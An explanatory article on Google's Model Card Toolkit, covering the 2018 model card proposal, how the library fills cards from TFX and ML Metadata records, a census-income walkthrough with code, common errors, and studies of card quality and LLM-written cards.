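# Google's Model Card Toolkit: generating model cards from machine learning metadata

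## What the toolkit is and what it builds on

The Model Card Toolkit (MCT) is an open-source Python library for producing model cards. A model card is a short structured document stating what a machine learning model is for, how its makers built and tested it, and where it fails. Google Research released the library on 29 July 2020. It fills in part of a card from records that a training pipeline has already stored, and a person writes the rest. The repository's owner archived it on 27 September 2024, making the code read-only, according to the notice on codesue's GitHub announcement *Model Card Toolkit is now part of TFX Addons*.

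### The model card

Model cards predate the toolkit. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) proposed that anyone who releases a trained model should publish a record of one or two pages with it. Eight of the paper's nine authors worked at Google. They argued that machine learning had nothing like the datasheets that come with electronic components, which show how a component performs under different test conditions. Someone choosing a face detector in 2018 usually couldn't look this up, and systematic errors came to light only after the model was in use. For example, Joy Buolamwini, a graduate student at the MIT Media Lab, discovered that commercial face recognition systems failed to detect her face. She and her collaborators later showed that computer vision systems made disproportionate errors on darker-skinned women.

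The proposed card has nine sections, which authors may adapt to the model and its readers.

| Section | What the card's author puts there |
|---|---|
| Model details | Developer, date, version, type of model, training method, licence, contact address |
| Intended use | Main uses and users, and uses that are out of scope |
| Factors | Groups of people, instruments and environments that may change performance, and which of them the card covers |
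| Metrics | Performance measures, decision thresholds, method of estimating uncertainty |
| Evaluation data | Datasets, reasons for choosing them, preprocessing |
| Training data | The same details where possible, otherwise at least the distribution over groups |
| Quantitative analyses | Results for each factor and for combinations of factors |
| Ethical considerations | Sensitive data, possible harms and who would suffer them, steps taken to reduce them |
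| Caveats and recommendations | Groups missing from the tests, further testing needed, other advice |

Mitchell and colleagues intended model cards for machine learning practitioners, developers of rival models, and programmers whose products use the model's predictions. They also wanted to reach policymakers, organisations deciding whether to adopt the technology, and people affected by the model's output, who might use the card to seek a remedy. Serving all these readers in two pages is difficult. *"Model Cards for Model Reporting" in 2024* (2024), a later review of the proposal, reports a concern that such documentation may suit practitioners and regulators better than the people affected. The format was still widely adopted, and *What's documented in AI?* (2024) analysed some 32,000 cards.

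Much of the 2018 paper is about test results and why a single overall score is not enough. An overall score is an average, so it mostly reflects how a model does on the largest group. A hypothetical test set might have 900 people from one group and 100 from another. A model that is right 95 percent of the time on the large group and 60 percent on the small one would score 91.5 percent overall, which looks respectable but does not show how poorly the model does on the small group. Mitchell and colleagues point to a similar problem outside computing. Engineers introduced crash-test dummies with typically female characteristics only after researchers had found that women were more likely than men to suffer serious head injuries in side impacts.

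Splitting the results by one characteristic at a time can still miss a problem, so "Model Cards for Model Reporting" also recommends "intersectional" results, which cover combinations of characteristics. The reasoning comes from a failed 1976 lawsuit that accused General Motors of discriminating against Black women. The judges noted that the company hired many women, as secretaries, and many Black people, in its factories, and concluded that it could not have discriminated against Black women. But the secretaries were white and the Black factory workers were men. Separate counts by sex and by race looked acceptable, and only a count by both together would have exposed the gap.

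The paper's sample card for a smile detector applies this to a model. The authors tested the detector on CelebA, a public collection of celebrity photographs, and split the results by age and gender. Among the measures they reported were two error rates. With FP for false positives (the model reports a smile where there is none), TP for true positives and FN for false negatives, they are:

- false discovery rate = FP / (FP + TP), the share of reported smiles that are wrong
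- false negative rate = FN / (FN + TP), the share of real smiles that the model misses

The false discovery rate was much higher for older men than for other groups, and the false negative rate was higher for men overall. Based on these figures, the card's advice is that the detector might suit an application that picks out fun moments from a photo collection, where finding a smile matters more than ruling one out, but may be a poor choice for a diverse audience. The card has no results by race or skin type, an acknowledged gap, because CelebA doesn't label either. Earlier research had linked skin type to disproportionate errors.

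A second sample card covers a classifier that scores how toxic an online comment is. Version 1 performed badly on sentences containing words such as "gay" and "lesbian", and by version 5 its developers had made the performance much more even. Mitchell and colleagues conclude that every new release needs an updated card. A team that retrains its models often would therefore have to do this documentation work often.

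"Model Cards for Model Reporting" says that a model card's accuracy depends on its author's honesty. It considers it unlikely, at least in the near term, that cards could be standardised tightly enough to prevent misleading ones, so it recommends other checks alongside them, such as third-party audits.

### Why Google wrote software for it

Google said it built the toolkit to reduce the work of making model cards. In the release-day announcement, *Introducing the Model Card Toolkit for Easier Model Transparency Reporting*, Fang and Miao (2020) described about a year of publishing cards for Google's own models. These included the open-source vision models of its MediaPipe team and, as VentureBeat's *Google releases Model Card Toolkit to promote AI model transparency* adds, the commercial face and object detection services in Google's Cloud Vision. Making such cards took "substantial time and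 effort". Someone had to evaluate the data and the model in detail, often repeat the evaluation on subsets of the data, write down the intended uses, limits and ethical concerns, and present it all so that outsiders could follow it.

Fang and Miao don't say how many hours any of this takes, and they don't measure how much the toolkit saves. The toolkit does some of the compiling and most of the presentation. In Google's design, other programs carry out the evaluation before the toolkit starts.

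The library has three parts, which Shukla (2020), in *Using Model Card Toolkit for TF Model Transparency*, a walkthrough from November of that year, lists as follows:

- a schema, the fixed list of fields that a card may contain and the type of each, written in JSON, a common text format for structured data
- a Python interface, the ModelCard data API, through which a developer sets those fields in code and renders the finished card
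- a component that reads stored metadata about the model and fills in the fields it can

The schema and the Python interface work without the metadata component. Shukla's demonstration uses them this way for a model that tells cats from dogs, with code that explicitly sets every field, including the warning that the model cannot classify other animals. Automatic filling requires a metadata store, and at launch Google aimed this feature at users of TensorFlow Extended (TFX), its open-source system for running machine learning pipelines. Other users had to fill in the fields themselves, then use a template to produce the card.

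### One model's path through a pipeline

TFX takes its name from TensorFlow, the machine learning library that Google made public in 2015. Google launched TFX internally in 2017 and released it publicly in early 2019 (Katsiapis, 2020, *Towards ML Engineering*). A TFX pipeline is a set of connected components that each do one job and pass on their output. TFX works out the order in which to run them from the inputs each one needs (TensorFlow, *Understanding TFX Pipelines*). For example, the evaluation step needs a trained model and test data, so it has to run after both exist.

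While the pipeline runs, a library called ML Metadata (MLMD) records it in a database. TensorFlow's guide to the library, *ML Metadata*, defines the kinds of entry. An artifact is a recorded output of a pipeline step, such as a dataset, a trained model or an evaluation result. An execution is the record of one run of a step, including the run's settings. An event links an execution to an artifact it used or produced.

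TensorFlow also publishes a tutorial notebook that takes one small model from raw data to finished card. The model predicts whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year from census data such as age, education, occupation, race and sex.

A component called ExampleGen reads the census file and splits it into a training set and an evaluation set. It produces an artifact that records the names of the two sets and the folder where they are stored.

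**Computing statistics.** StatisticsGen then summarises each set using TensorFlow Data Validation (TFDV), a library that computes dataset statistics and can flag missing or odd values. The summaries are a new artifact. Two further steps prepare the columns for training. One of them produces a schema describing the census data, which is unrelated to the schema for a model card's fields.

Trainer fits a small neural network with 14,289 parameters, which reaches about 81 percent accuracy on validation data. MLMD records only the trained model's identification number (12), its type ("Model"), the folder that contains it, the component that produced it, a publication state, and the TFX version (1.5.0). The weights are stored in the folder, not in the database.

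Evaluator tests the model on the evaluation set with TensorFlow Model Analysis (TFMA), the library that computes performance metrics. The developer can have TFMA compute each metric separately for slices, which are subsets of the data such as one sex or one race. The notebook computes results for the whole set, each race, each sex, and each combination of race and sex, with confidence intervals. Evaluator saves the results in a folder, and MLMD stores an artifact of type "ModelEvaluation" that points to it.

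The slices link the toolkit to the 2018 paper, since they supply the group-by-group and intersectional results that Mitchell and colleagues wanted. TensorFlow's *TFX User Guide* recommends them for a similar reason, that good performance on a dominant group can mask unacceptable performance on a smaller one. The census model illustrates this problem. People earning $50,000 or less outnumber the rest in the data by just over three to one, so a program that put everyone in the lower-earning group would be right a little more than 75 percent of the time. The model's 81 percent is only modestly better. According to the notebook, the model recognises lower earners well and higher earners poorly, and the imbalance is worse among women.

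Because events connect all these entries, software can trace an evaluation back to the model, and the model back to the data that went into it. Engineers can use MLMD to find out, for example, which dataset a model trained on, with what settings, and under which version of TensorFlow. TensorFlow's guide compares the database to ordinary software logs. Katsiapis compares the trail of artifacts to a stack trace, the list of function calls that shows programmers where a program crashed. The toolkit reuses these records, whose obvious users were engineers looking for faults, in a document that policymakers and the public may also read.

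### What the records leave out

A pipeline records what its steps did and measured, but not what the model is meant for or whom it could harm, because no step produces that information.

Even the measurements depend on the developer's choices, because TFMA computes only the slices the developer lists. The census file has columns for age and country of origin, but the notebook slices by neither. Its evaluation therefore has no separate result for older men, the group on which the 2018 smile detector raised the most false alarms. A card built from those records can show accuracy by race and sex in detail but have nothing on age.

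Before the notebook's final step, the developer describes the model's purpose and possible harms by hand, writing an overview, a use case, limitations and ethical considerations. Some of this text draws on numbers that the pipeline can supply. For example, TFDV can count about two men for every woman in the data, but a person has to decide that this is a limitation worth warning readers about and suggest what to do about it. Other passages have no counterpart in the database, such as the statement that this is not a production model, or the worry that readers might infer from the card that the attributes in this dataset are the only ones that predict income.

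MLMD accepts user-defined properties, and the example in TensorFlow's guide attaches a free-text note to an experiment. A team could store a statement of purpose the same way, but someone would have to write it first.

The notebook also contains a mistake that shows how easily this handwritten text can be lost. Its code puts the text into a Python dictionary, which stores each value under a key, and uses the keys for model details and considerations three times each. Python keeps only the last value for a repeated key, so the card-making component receives only the owner's contact details and the ethical considerations. The overview, the use case and the limitations are lost, and the log for that step contains no warning.

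## Generating a card step by step

### The fields on a card

The toolkit's schema sorts a card's fields into four groups: model details, model parameters, quantitative analysis and considerations. A TFX pipeline's records can fill parts of the first three, as the table below shows. The table is based on the list of artifacts and executions in TensorFlow's guide to the format, *Model Card*, and on its reference pages for the library, such as *model_card_toolkit.ModelDetails*.

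| Group | Field | Can metadata fill it? |
|---|---|---|
| Model details | Name, version | Yes, from the Trainer execution |
| | Path to the stored model | Yes, from the record of the deployed model |
| | Overview, longer documentation, owners, licences, references, citations | No |
| Model parameters | Datasets | Plots of the data, from TFDV statistics |
| | Architecture, input format, output format | No |
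| Quantitative analysis | Performance metrics | Yes, from TFMA results |
| | Graphs | Yes, plots of the TFMA metrics by slice |
| Considerations | Users, use cases, limitations, trade-offs, ethical considerations | No |

Each performance metric is a record with a type (such as accuracy), a value, a slice and a confidence interval. According to the notes for *Release 1.2.0*, that version began filling in these records whenever the toolkit found a TFMA result in the metadata store.

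For the considerations group, TensorFlow advises talking to other model developers, the people who produced the data, and the people the model's output may affect.

The toolkit's schema has no field for the "factors" section of the 2018 proposal. A card can show results by race because every metric has a slice label, but the author has to use the limitations or overview section to explain why they chose race and left out age. Adding a field is hard because the toolkit enforces the schema strictly, though according to the guide, version 2.0 will relax this. The tutorial in mtpatter's *model-card-demo* shows how to add custom fields by editing the schema, the Python classes and the page template before installing the library.

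### From an empty card to a finished page

The basic procedure takes five steps, and in Python it looks like this:

```python
import model_card_toolkit as mct

toolkit = mct.ModelCardToolkit(output_dir="income_card")  # 1. initialise
card = toolkit.scaffold_assets()                          # 2. create files
card.model_details.overview = "Predicts income band."     # 3. edit
toolkit.update_model_card(card)                           # 4. save edits
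page = toolkit.export_format(output_file="income.html")   # 5. render
```

The first line after the import names a working folder. It can also name a source of metadata, which this example leaves out.

Next, `scaffold_assets` creates a data file for the card, a document and a template in the folder, and returns the card as a Python object. If the developer has supplied an MLMD source, the toolkit also fills in fields and draws plots before the author starts editing, and saves the card in the metadata store as an artifact.

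The developer edits the card by assigning values to the object's fields. `update_model_card` then writes the object back to the data file, and `export_format` combines that file with the template. `export_format` returns the finished document as text and also saves it to a file, named `model_card.html` unless the developer picks another name. According to TensorFlow, the export overwrites any existing file of the same name, so a team that wants to keep the card for an earlier release needs a new file name each time.

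Step 4 is easy to forget. Unless the developer passes the card object directly to `export_format`, the toolkit reads the card from the data file, so the page will be missing any edits made since the last save.

The data file is in protobuf (protocol buffers), a Google format for structured data whose fields and their types are set in a separate definition. The toolkit can also save a card as JSON and load it later, so the author of the next release's card can start from the last one. When reading JSON into a card, `from_json` overwrites every field, while `merge_from_json` changes only the fields that the JSON contains and is therefore the function to use for correcting one owner's address.

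The same data file stores plots, encoded in base64, which represents an image's bytes as ordinary characters. The toolkit includes a helper that converts figures from Matplotlib, a common Python plotting library, to this format.

The card's layout comes from a template for Jinja, a Python tool that replaces placeholders in a text file with values, in this case the card's fields. The default template produces a web page, and the library also has a Markdown example. Developers can write templates for any other text-based format, including LaTeX. Because the template is separate from the data, a team can use one card to produce both a web page for the public and a Markdown file for its code repository.

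### Where the contents come from

A developer can type in the card's contents, have the toolkit read them from stored results, or add a pipeline component that generates a card during each run.

**Typing everything in Python** works for a model built with any machine learning library, and it suits a single card for a model trained outside TFX. The author computes the metrics elsewhere and enters them one by one. An example from TensorFlow has six entries because it reports two metrics, each overall and for two classes. The number of entries grows quickly with more slices. The census data has five race categories and two sexes, so results for the whole set, each race, each sex and each combination come to 18 slices. Three metrics would mean typing 54 numbers, or writing code to copy them across. The toolkit has no evaluation results to check these numbers against, so any copying mistake would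 appear on the card.

**Reading stored results.** For a team that already runs TFX, the simplest source is the MLMD database. TensorFlow's *model_card_toolkit.MlmdSource* lists the two inputs the toolkit needs, a connection to the store and the path to the trained model. The toolkit follows the recorded links from that model to the relevant statistics and evaluation. This route suits a team that wants a person to review the filled-in fields and add the rest before publishing the card.

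A team without a metadata database can still avoid entering the numbers by hand. TensorFlow's *model_card_toolkit.Source* describes an object that bundles TFMA results, TFDV statistics and a reference to the deployed model. For the results, and likewise for the statistics, the developer provides either file paths or artifacts, but not both. The developer has to enter the model's name and version because there is no Trainer execution to read them from.

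By default, the toolkit includes every metric and every column of the data. TensorFlow's *model_card_toolkit.TfmaSource* lets the developer list either the metrics to include or the metrics to exclude, but not both. TensorFlow's *model_card_toolkit.TfdvSource* offers the same choice for columns. These lists only select from results that already exist.

**ModelCardGenerator** is a TFX component that produces a card as one step of the pipeline. According to TensorFlow's *Model Cards in TFX*, it takes dataset statistics, a model evaluation and a pushed model (one deployed by the pipeline's Pusher component). The developer can add handwritten fields as JSON and list several templates, each with a file name, so that one run produces both a web page and a Markdown file. The component writes the documents to a `model_card` folder. In the recorded census run, TensorFlow connected only the statistics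 and the evaluation, and the component still produced a card artifact. A team could therefore generate a card before deciding whether to deploy the model.

ModelCardGenerator is the best fit for a team that retrains often, because every run produces a card with fresh numbers. But the handwritten text is part of the pipeline's settings, so the component reprints it unchanged until someone edits it. For example, a warning that the model misses most high earners would stay on the card after retraining had fixed the problem, next to plots showing the improvement.

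Supplied JSON also overwrites metadata when both give a value for the same field, whether the developer passes the JSON to ModelCardGenerator or to `scaffold_assets`. This is useful for replacing an obscure model name with a readable one, but riskier for the version. The example in TensorFlow's guide to the component sets the version to "v0.1" in the JSON, so a pipeline that copied it would label every later model v0.1 as well. The same example gives the owner and the limitation as plain strings. The toolkit's classes define limitations as a list, and the census run supplies owners as a list of names and contact addresses, so the census version is safer to copy.

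### The census notebook from model to card

TensorFlow's *Demonstração do kit de ferramentas de cartão de modelo MLMD* is a Portuguese copy of the census income notebook, run in February 2021. It is older than the edition that uses ModelCardGenerator, and it builds the card by reading the MLMD store.

The model is a "wide and deep" classifier with two branches. The deep branch passes three numerical columns (capital gain, capital loss and hours worked per week) through four layers of 100, 70, 48 and 34 units. The wide branch turns the other columns, such as occupation and age band, into 1,710 yes-or-no inputs and connects them directly to the output. The deep layers have 12,544 parameters and the final layer has 1,745, for a total of 14,289.

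Trainer runs for 100 steps of 40 records each, so the model learns from about 4,000 records. The notebook's log includes the parameter count and the number of steps, but the toolkit takes only the model's name and version from the Trainer execution. The card's author didn't add the parameter count or step count manually, so they aren't on the card.

For every slice, Evaluator then computes the number of examples, the accuracy and a set of error rates. The error rates depend on a threshold. The model outputs a number between 0 and 1, and with the notebook's threshold of 0.5, a score above 0.5 counts as a prediction that the person earns more than $50,000. The author later picks two of these rates for the card. One is the false negative rate, which here is the share of higher earners whom the model misses. The other is the false positive rate, the share of lower earners whom it puts in the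 higher group. With TN for true negatives (lower earners whom the model classifies correctly), the formula is:

false positive rate = FP / (FP + TN)

Raising the threshold would generally lower the false positive rate and raise the false negative rate, so neither figure means much without it.

TFMA calculates the confidence intervals by the jackknife. This method recomputes a metric several times, leaving out a different part of the data each time, and uses the spread of the answers to estimate the uncertainty. For k equal parts, with θᵢ for the result without part i and θ̄ for the average of those results, the usual formula is:

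standard error = √[ ((k − 1) / k) × Σ(θᵢ − θ̄)² ]

A small slice tends to have a wide interval because leaving out a few people can change its result noticeably. This matters here because, as the notebook's author points out, white people outnumber all other groups combined in the dataset.

The notebook sets no minimum score for the model, so Evaluator skips validation, according to its log. The toolkit would have made a card for a much worse model in the same way.

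**Choosing the plots.** `scaffold_assets` fills the card with many more plots than a reader would want. The author writes a short function that keeps only the plots whose names begin with an entry on a list, then sorts them by name. For the performance section, the list contains the false positive and false negative rates at a threshold of 0.5, accuracy, and the number of examples for each combination of race and sex. For the training and evaluation data, the list contains only the counts by race and by sex.

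Since the function compares the beginnings of names, the accuracy entry keeps the accuracy plots for every slicing. The example-count entry includes "Race_X_Sex", so it keeps only the plot for that slicing. A misspelt entry matches nothing and raises no error, so its plot is missing from the card. Checking the finished page against the list can catch this.

The author also writes a caption for each of the three groups of plots. In the training data caption, the author explains that they chose these plots to show users the imbalance between groups.

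| Part of the census card | Who or what supplied it |
|---|---|
| Name | Author, replacing any name from the Trainer execution |
| Version | Toolkit, from the Trainer execution |
| Overview and owners | Author |
| Use cases, limitations, ethical considerations | Author |
| Plots of race and sex in the training and evaluation data | Toolkit, from TFDV statistics; author chose which to keep |
| Plots of accuracy and error rates | Toolkit, from TFMA results; author chose the slices, the threshold and the plots |
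| Plot captions | Author |
| Licence, references, citations, architecture, users, trade-offs | Nobody |

The toolkit draws every plot, and the author writes nearly every sentence. As the last row indicates, the toolkit can produce a page with a field left blank, so a successful run doesn't mean that the card is complete.

This older edition assigns each piece of text directly to its field, so the overview, use case and limitations all appear on the card. The later edition loses them because it repeats dictionary keys.

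### Errors and silent gaps

Initialising the toolkit raises a `ValueError` if it can't find a model at the path the developer gave. The census notebook takes this path from Trainer's output, which avoids typing mistakes. But by default it stores both the model and the metadata database in a temporary folder, which may no longer exist when someone returns to make or correct the card. A developer who expects to return can avoid this by giving the notebook a permanent folder and database at the start.

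Calling `export_format` before `scaffold_assets` also raises a `ValueError`, because there is no card to export yet. `update_model_card` rejects a card that doesn't fit the schema, and the functions that read JSON reject malformed text and unknown fields. These checks cover only the form of the card, so a false statement of the right type passes all of them.

Missing slices, such as the census model's results by age, cause no error. To include results by age, the developer has to add the slice to Evaluator's settings, rerun the evaluation and regenerate the card. Adding age to the list of plots after the evaluation won't help. Slicing on the existing age column would produce a separate result for every year of age, many based on very few people. A column of age bands would be more useful, but someone has to create it before the evaluation.

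Code copied from older examples can fail too, because several calls and fields changed between versions:

| Older code | Newer code |
|---|---|
| `ModelCardToolkit(mlmd_store=..., model_uri=...)` | `ModelCardToolkit(mlmd_source=MlmdSource(...))` |
| `update_model_card_json(card)` | `update_model_card(card)` |
| `export_format(template_path, output_file)` | `export_format(model_card, template_path, output_file)` |
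| `model_details.license` and `model_details.citation` | `model_details.licenses` and `model_details.citations` |
| `model_parameters.data.train` | `model_parameters.data`, a list of datasets |

The 2021 census notebook uses the old forms of the constructor, the update call and the dataset field. It pins the version of TFX but not the version of the toolkit, so a fresh installation may include a toolkit version that doesn't match the notebook's code. Shukla limited the 2020 walkthrough to toolkit versions from 0.1.1 up to but not including 0.2, which avoids this problem.

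Some of TensorFlow's own pages also contradict one another. The overview page, *Model Card Toolkit*, still shows `update_model_card_json`, which version 1.2.0 removed. The guide to ModelCardGenerator imports the component from the toolkit, but since version 2.0.0 it has belonged to a separate package, TFX Addons. The 2.0.0 reference lists ModelCardGenerator with the value `None`, so a pipeline that follows the guide could import the name without an error and fail only when it tries to create the component.

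## Checking whether a generated card is informative

### Comparing accuracy with a constant guess

Even if the toolkit copies the census model's accuracy of about 81 percent onto a card correctly, readers can't tell whether that accuracy is good unless they also know the score for a constant guess. Here, always answering "low" scores just over 75 percent.

In a group of 1,000 people with roughly the same ratio as the data, 750 are low earners and 250 are high earners. Guessing "low earner" for everyone produces 250 mistakes, while a model with 81 percent accuracy makes 190. Training has therefore removed 60 of the 250 mistakes, or about a quarter.

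Accuracy also doesn't tell readers who the 190 people are. Write TPR for the true positive rate (the share of high earners the model finds) and TNR for the true negative rate (the share of low earners it classifies correctly). Then:

accuracy = 0.75 × TNR + 0.25 × TPR

Quite different models come out at 81 percent:

| TNR | TPR | Low earners misclassified (of 750) | High earners missed (of 250) |
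|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 54% | 75 | 115 |
| 94% | 42% | 45 | 145 |
| 98% | 30% | 15 | 175 |
| 100% | 24% | 0 | 190 |

According to the limitations note in TensorFlow's notebook, the true positive rate (TPR) "seems quite low", especially among women, because the data has so few high-earning women. The note doesn't give the rate, so readers have to work it out from the plot of the false negative rate, which is 1 − TPR. The later edition keeps the measurements but omits the note.

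A developer needs to repeat the comparison for each slice. Suppose 90 percent of the women in a test set were low earners. The constant guess would score 90 percent for women, so a model that scored 88 percent for them would do worse than the constant guess, even though it would seem to do better on women than on people overall. A developer can guard against this by adding the number of high and low earners in each slice to the card. A team could also set Evaluator's minimum score above the constant guess's score.

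### What the schema cannot check

A small fault got through in Shukla's card for a model that tells cats from dogs. The code labels one accuracy slice "cat" and the other "Dog", and the walkthrough still produces a finished card. People will overlook the capital letter, but if the next release's card uses "dog", a script comparing the two cards could treat "Dog" and "dog" as different groups.

The same code enters the version date under the key `data`, probably a typo for `date`. Software can in principle catch a wrong key by checking it against a schema of permitted keys, but a schema can't list the right slice names in advance because they depend on the dataset.

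The example has other weaknesses besides spelling. Shukla's text describes the accuracy values as synthetic, but a metric record has no field for this, so an invented 0.95 would look the same on the card as a measured one. The use case on the card is that the model classifies images of cats and dogs, which correctly describes what the model does but leaves out who would want that and why.

Shukla recommends that authors review the finished card, especially qualitative fields such as ethical considerations, with their own team and with people further from the project. Reviewers should ask whether a developer, a policymaker and someone who might use the model could all understand the language, and whether the card covers all the potential uses and their consequences. Someone new to the cats-and-dogs project would probably notice the empty use case sooner than its developers.

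### What published cards contain

Researchers have studied model cards in some detail but have hardly looked at cards made with this toolkit. Bhat, Coursey and colleagues (2023), in *Aspirations and Practice of ML Model Documentation*, searched GitHub for code that imports the toolkit and found only one repository with a model card. The search measured adoption in public code, so it missed private projects and doesn't show whether the toolkit's cards are better or worse than others. Findings from other studies of model cards apply to the toolkit only by analogy.

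Bhat and colleagues compared 132 documents: 50 for popular models shared on Hugging Face, 24 model cards from GitHub, 28 from companies, and 30 documents from GitHub projects that don't mention model cards. They first tried to grade how well each document covered each topic, but the raters disagreed too often. Instead, they asked 22 yes-or-no questions based on the 2018 proposal, such as whether the document explains when not to use the model. A vague explanation therefore counts as much as a precise one.

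Even on this generous test, 18 of the 22 kinds of information each appeared in fewer than half of the documents. Only 32 percent covered out-of-scope uses and 35 percent discussed bias or ethics. Fewer than 10 percent described a process for dealing with ethical problems, and fewer than 10 percent gave measurements to support the discussion.

Some answers that earned a "yes" were thin. On ethics, one company's card said only that the developers had tried to avoid bias by leaving demographic data out of the model. Nvidia's card for its PeopleNet detector is far more useful because it lists conditions that a buyer can check for. The model may fail on objects smaller than 10 by 10 pixels, on objects more than 20 percent hidden, and in dark lighting.

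Hugging Face labels every model's README file a "model card" and publishes guidance on writing one. On average, its cards contained about as much as the GitHub documents that never mention the term. The label and guidance evidently weren't enough to make the cards more informative, which suggests that a tool probably won't help much with the difficult fields if it mainly just provides them.

*What's documented in AI?* covers far more cards in less depth. Its 32,111 cards came from 74,970 Hugging Face models available in October 2022. A program searched the cards for keywords to identify which sections each one had.

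| Section | All cards | 100 most downloaded |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 74.3% | 81% |
| Limitations | 17.4% | 39% |
| Evaluation | 15.4% | 47% |
| Citation | 14.4% | 67% |
| Environmental impact | 2.0% | 9% |

The environmental impact row contains the best evidence on automation. Of the 639 cards with this section, 542 (84.8 percent) apparently got it from AutoNLP or AutoTrain, tools that build a model and write part of its card. Fill rates were rising for training and environmental impact but falling for the other sections. Automation can evidently fill a neglected field when software can calculate the contents. By analogy, the toolkit should help most with evaluation, which five out of six cards lacked.

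In the same paper, a Hugging Face employee wrote detailed cards for 42 popular models that had little or no documentation. Each card ran to roughly 600 words and took about 40 minutes, a useful estimate of the time needed to write one by hand, excluding any new testing. Weekly downloads of these models then rose moderately compared with 92 similar models. The increase shows that cards attract users, but it doesn't show whether cards help them choose more wisely.

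### Newer studies of card quality

More recent samples of model cards look fuller. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) examined 100 Hugging Face cards and found architecture, evaluation metrics and computing requirements in more than 90 percent, and out-of-scope uses in roughly 60 percent. *Learning From the Best* (2026) found explicit text on intended use, limitations, risks or misuse in 12 of 18 popular cards.

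The average card may not have improved that much. The 18 cards had a median length of about 1,040 words, more than twice the median for popular models in the same study, and the studies define a completed section differently. *AdaQE-CG* (2026) reports that more popular models have more complete cards, which is consistent with the table above. Bhat and colleagues found no such difference between the 100 most downloaded models and the next 270, but all of these models were popular.

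Completeness is a weak measure of whether a card is informative. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (2026) examines machine-readable inventories of Hugging Face models and warns that documentation may be worse than the presence of a field suggests. Limitations, safety information and dataset declarations were among the largest gaps.

A full card doesn't guarantee a good model either. Through manual inspection of cards, *Model Hubs and Beyond* (2025) found only a weak positive correlation between how comprehensive a card was and how well its model performed. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) cites earlier research that found a significant gap between the performance providers claimed and what independent users got. A figure copied exactly from the developer's own test results can still be a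 poor guide to performance on someone else's data.

### Cards written by language models

The toolkit leaves the prose to a person, but a language model can also write it. In an early attempt, *Unlocking Model Insights* (2023) tested language models with 20 questions about each of 25 machine learning models, and the answers were poor. *Automatic Generation of Model and Data Cards* (2024) introduced CardGen, which retrieves passages from a model's repository and papers before writing. According to *MetaGAI* (2026), which provides a larger benchmark for such systems, CardGen showed that automatic generation can make documentation more complete.

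Toma, Grewal and Bezemer (2026) give the most detailed results in *Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM*. They built MCTidy, which rearranges an existing card under standard headings, and MCGenie, which writes a new card from the repository's files and any associated paper. They tried both on 48 Hugging Face models. Each model already had an English card of at least 1,000 words, so the group was unusually well documented.

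MCTidy was instructed not to add anything, but people who checked its output found invented or misinterpreted content in 147 of 1,440 sections, about 10 percent. The sections on intended users and ethical considerations had errors most often, each in 15 of the 48 cards. When the original listed few or no users, MCTidy tended to write something like "researchers, developers, businesses, and educators". In 10 cards, it copied the template's description of the ethics section into the section itself. In one card, it added broad claims about safety practices that weren't in the original.

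The toolkit leaves these fields blank. A blank field at least shows the reader that nobody supplied an answer, which a plausible list of users would hide.

For MCGenie, Toma and colleagues removed the existing cards and had Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro write new ones, with a source for every statement. A panel of language models judged 26 of the 48 cards entirely correct. The other 22 typically had one faulty section. About 60 percent of the errors were misstatements of what the cited source said, often about a number such as a dataset's size, and about 23 percent were claims with no support in the files.

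The files sometimes conflicted. MCGenie's card for the speech recogniser Whisper large-v3 listed 80 frequency channels for the audio input, citing the paper, but the model's configuration file had 128. A program that reads the model's own configuration would get this right, which favours the toolkit's approach for anything a pipeline records.

The panel's verdict deserves some caution because Gemini 2.5 Pro both wrote the cards and was one of the two main judges, and nobody checked by hand whether the sections marked as wrong really were. The models in both experiments also date from 2025, and newer ones may well make fewer mistakes.

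Better language models won't fill every gap. Of the 48 original cards, 44 had no intersectional results, and 41 of MCGenie's versions lacked them. If nobody has tested a model on older women, a language model has no result to find. The toolkit's pipeline has an advantage here because TFMA can run the missing test once a developer asks for it.

### The arguments for and against automation

In *Improving governance outcomes through AI documentation*, Winecoff and Bogen (2024) reviewed 37 proposed documentation frameworks and 22 papers with empirical findings. They left out automated documentation libraries, so they did not assess the toolkit, but they did weigh automation in general.

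Their case for it is mostly about accuracy and time. Writing documentation by hand is slow and error-prone, especially when people have to leave their usual tools to do it. People in a hurry also reuse text from documents about other systems. Software that reads a metric from a stored evaluation can't mistype it, though it will repeat any mistake in the evaluation. An auditor can use the MLMD records to trace a suspicious figure to its run, whereas a number typed by hand has no such record.

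Automation also keeps the figures up to date when a team retrains a model, but the handwritten parts can fall behind, as they do with ModelCardGenerator. Winecoff and Bogen point out that the details most important for managing risk may be the most likely to go stale, because they are the hardest to automate. This is a reason to date the prose and review it at each release, but hardly a reason to go back to copying metrics by hand, since the numbers would then have the same problem.

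Automation didn't create the problem of empty and boilerplate fields. Most of the cards that Bhat and colleagues read had nothing on ethics, and the toolkit had almost no part in producing them. Automation could make the problem harder to see, though, because a page with neat plots and confidence intervals looks finished even if nobody has considered who might be harmed. This is plausible, but none of these studies tested whether readers trust such a page too much. A simple remedy would be for the template to print "not provided" in place of a blank.

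A more serious objection is that automation reduces reflection, since writing a card is partly meant to make developers think about what they have built. Some experts want people to complete documentation by hand even where software could do it. But Winecoff and Bogen warn that overworked staff may get around a manual process by automating it themselves, without oversight. An obvious way would be to have a language model invent the ethics section.

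Retyping a false positive rate takes no thought, so it makes sense to automate the measurements and prompt people for the rest. Bhat and colleagues built a tool along these lines called DocML. It is an extension for JupyterLab, a program in which data scientists write and run code in notebooks. DocML "nudges" the author by showing the standard card sections beside the code, explaining what belongs in each, and warning about empty ones when the author exports the card. For "traceability", it links sections of the card to the code they describe, so that an author who changes the code can find the text to update.

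In a test of DocML with 16 people, eight used the tool and eight worked without it. Each person had about 20 minutes to choose a model and complete its card, and another 20 to build a new model and update the card. Three of the eight people with DocML added something about ethics, and none of the others did.

That is weak evidence, because if the tool made no difference and three of the 16 participants were going to write about ethics anyway, all three would land in the DocML group one time in ten. Because of a technical fault, one of the three also got access to the tool only at the end of the second task. DocML also did not make the cards more accurate in the one respect that can be counted from the study. The researchers had planted three inconsistencies in the card that everyone started from. The DocML group fixed nine of a possible 24, and the group without it fixed ten.

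DocML's links between text and code look more promising. People without DocML spent much of their time scrolling to find the relevant code, while seven of the eight people with DocML used the links.

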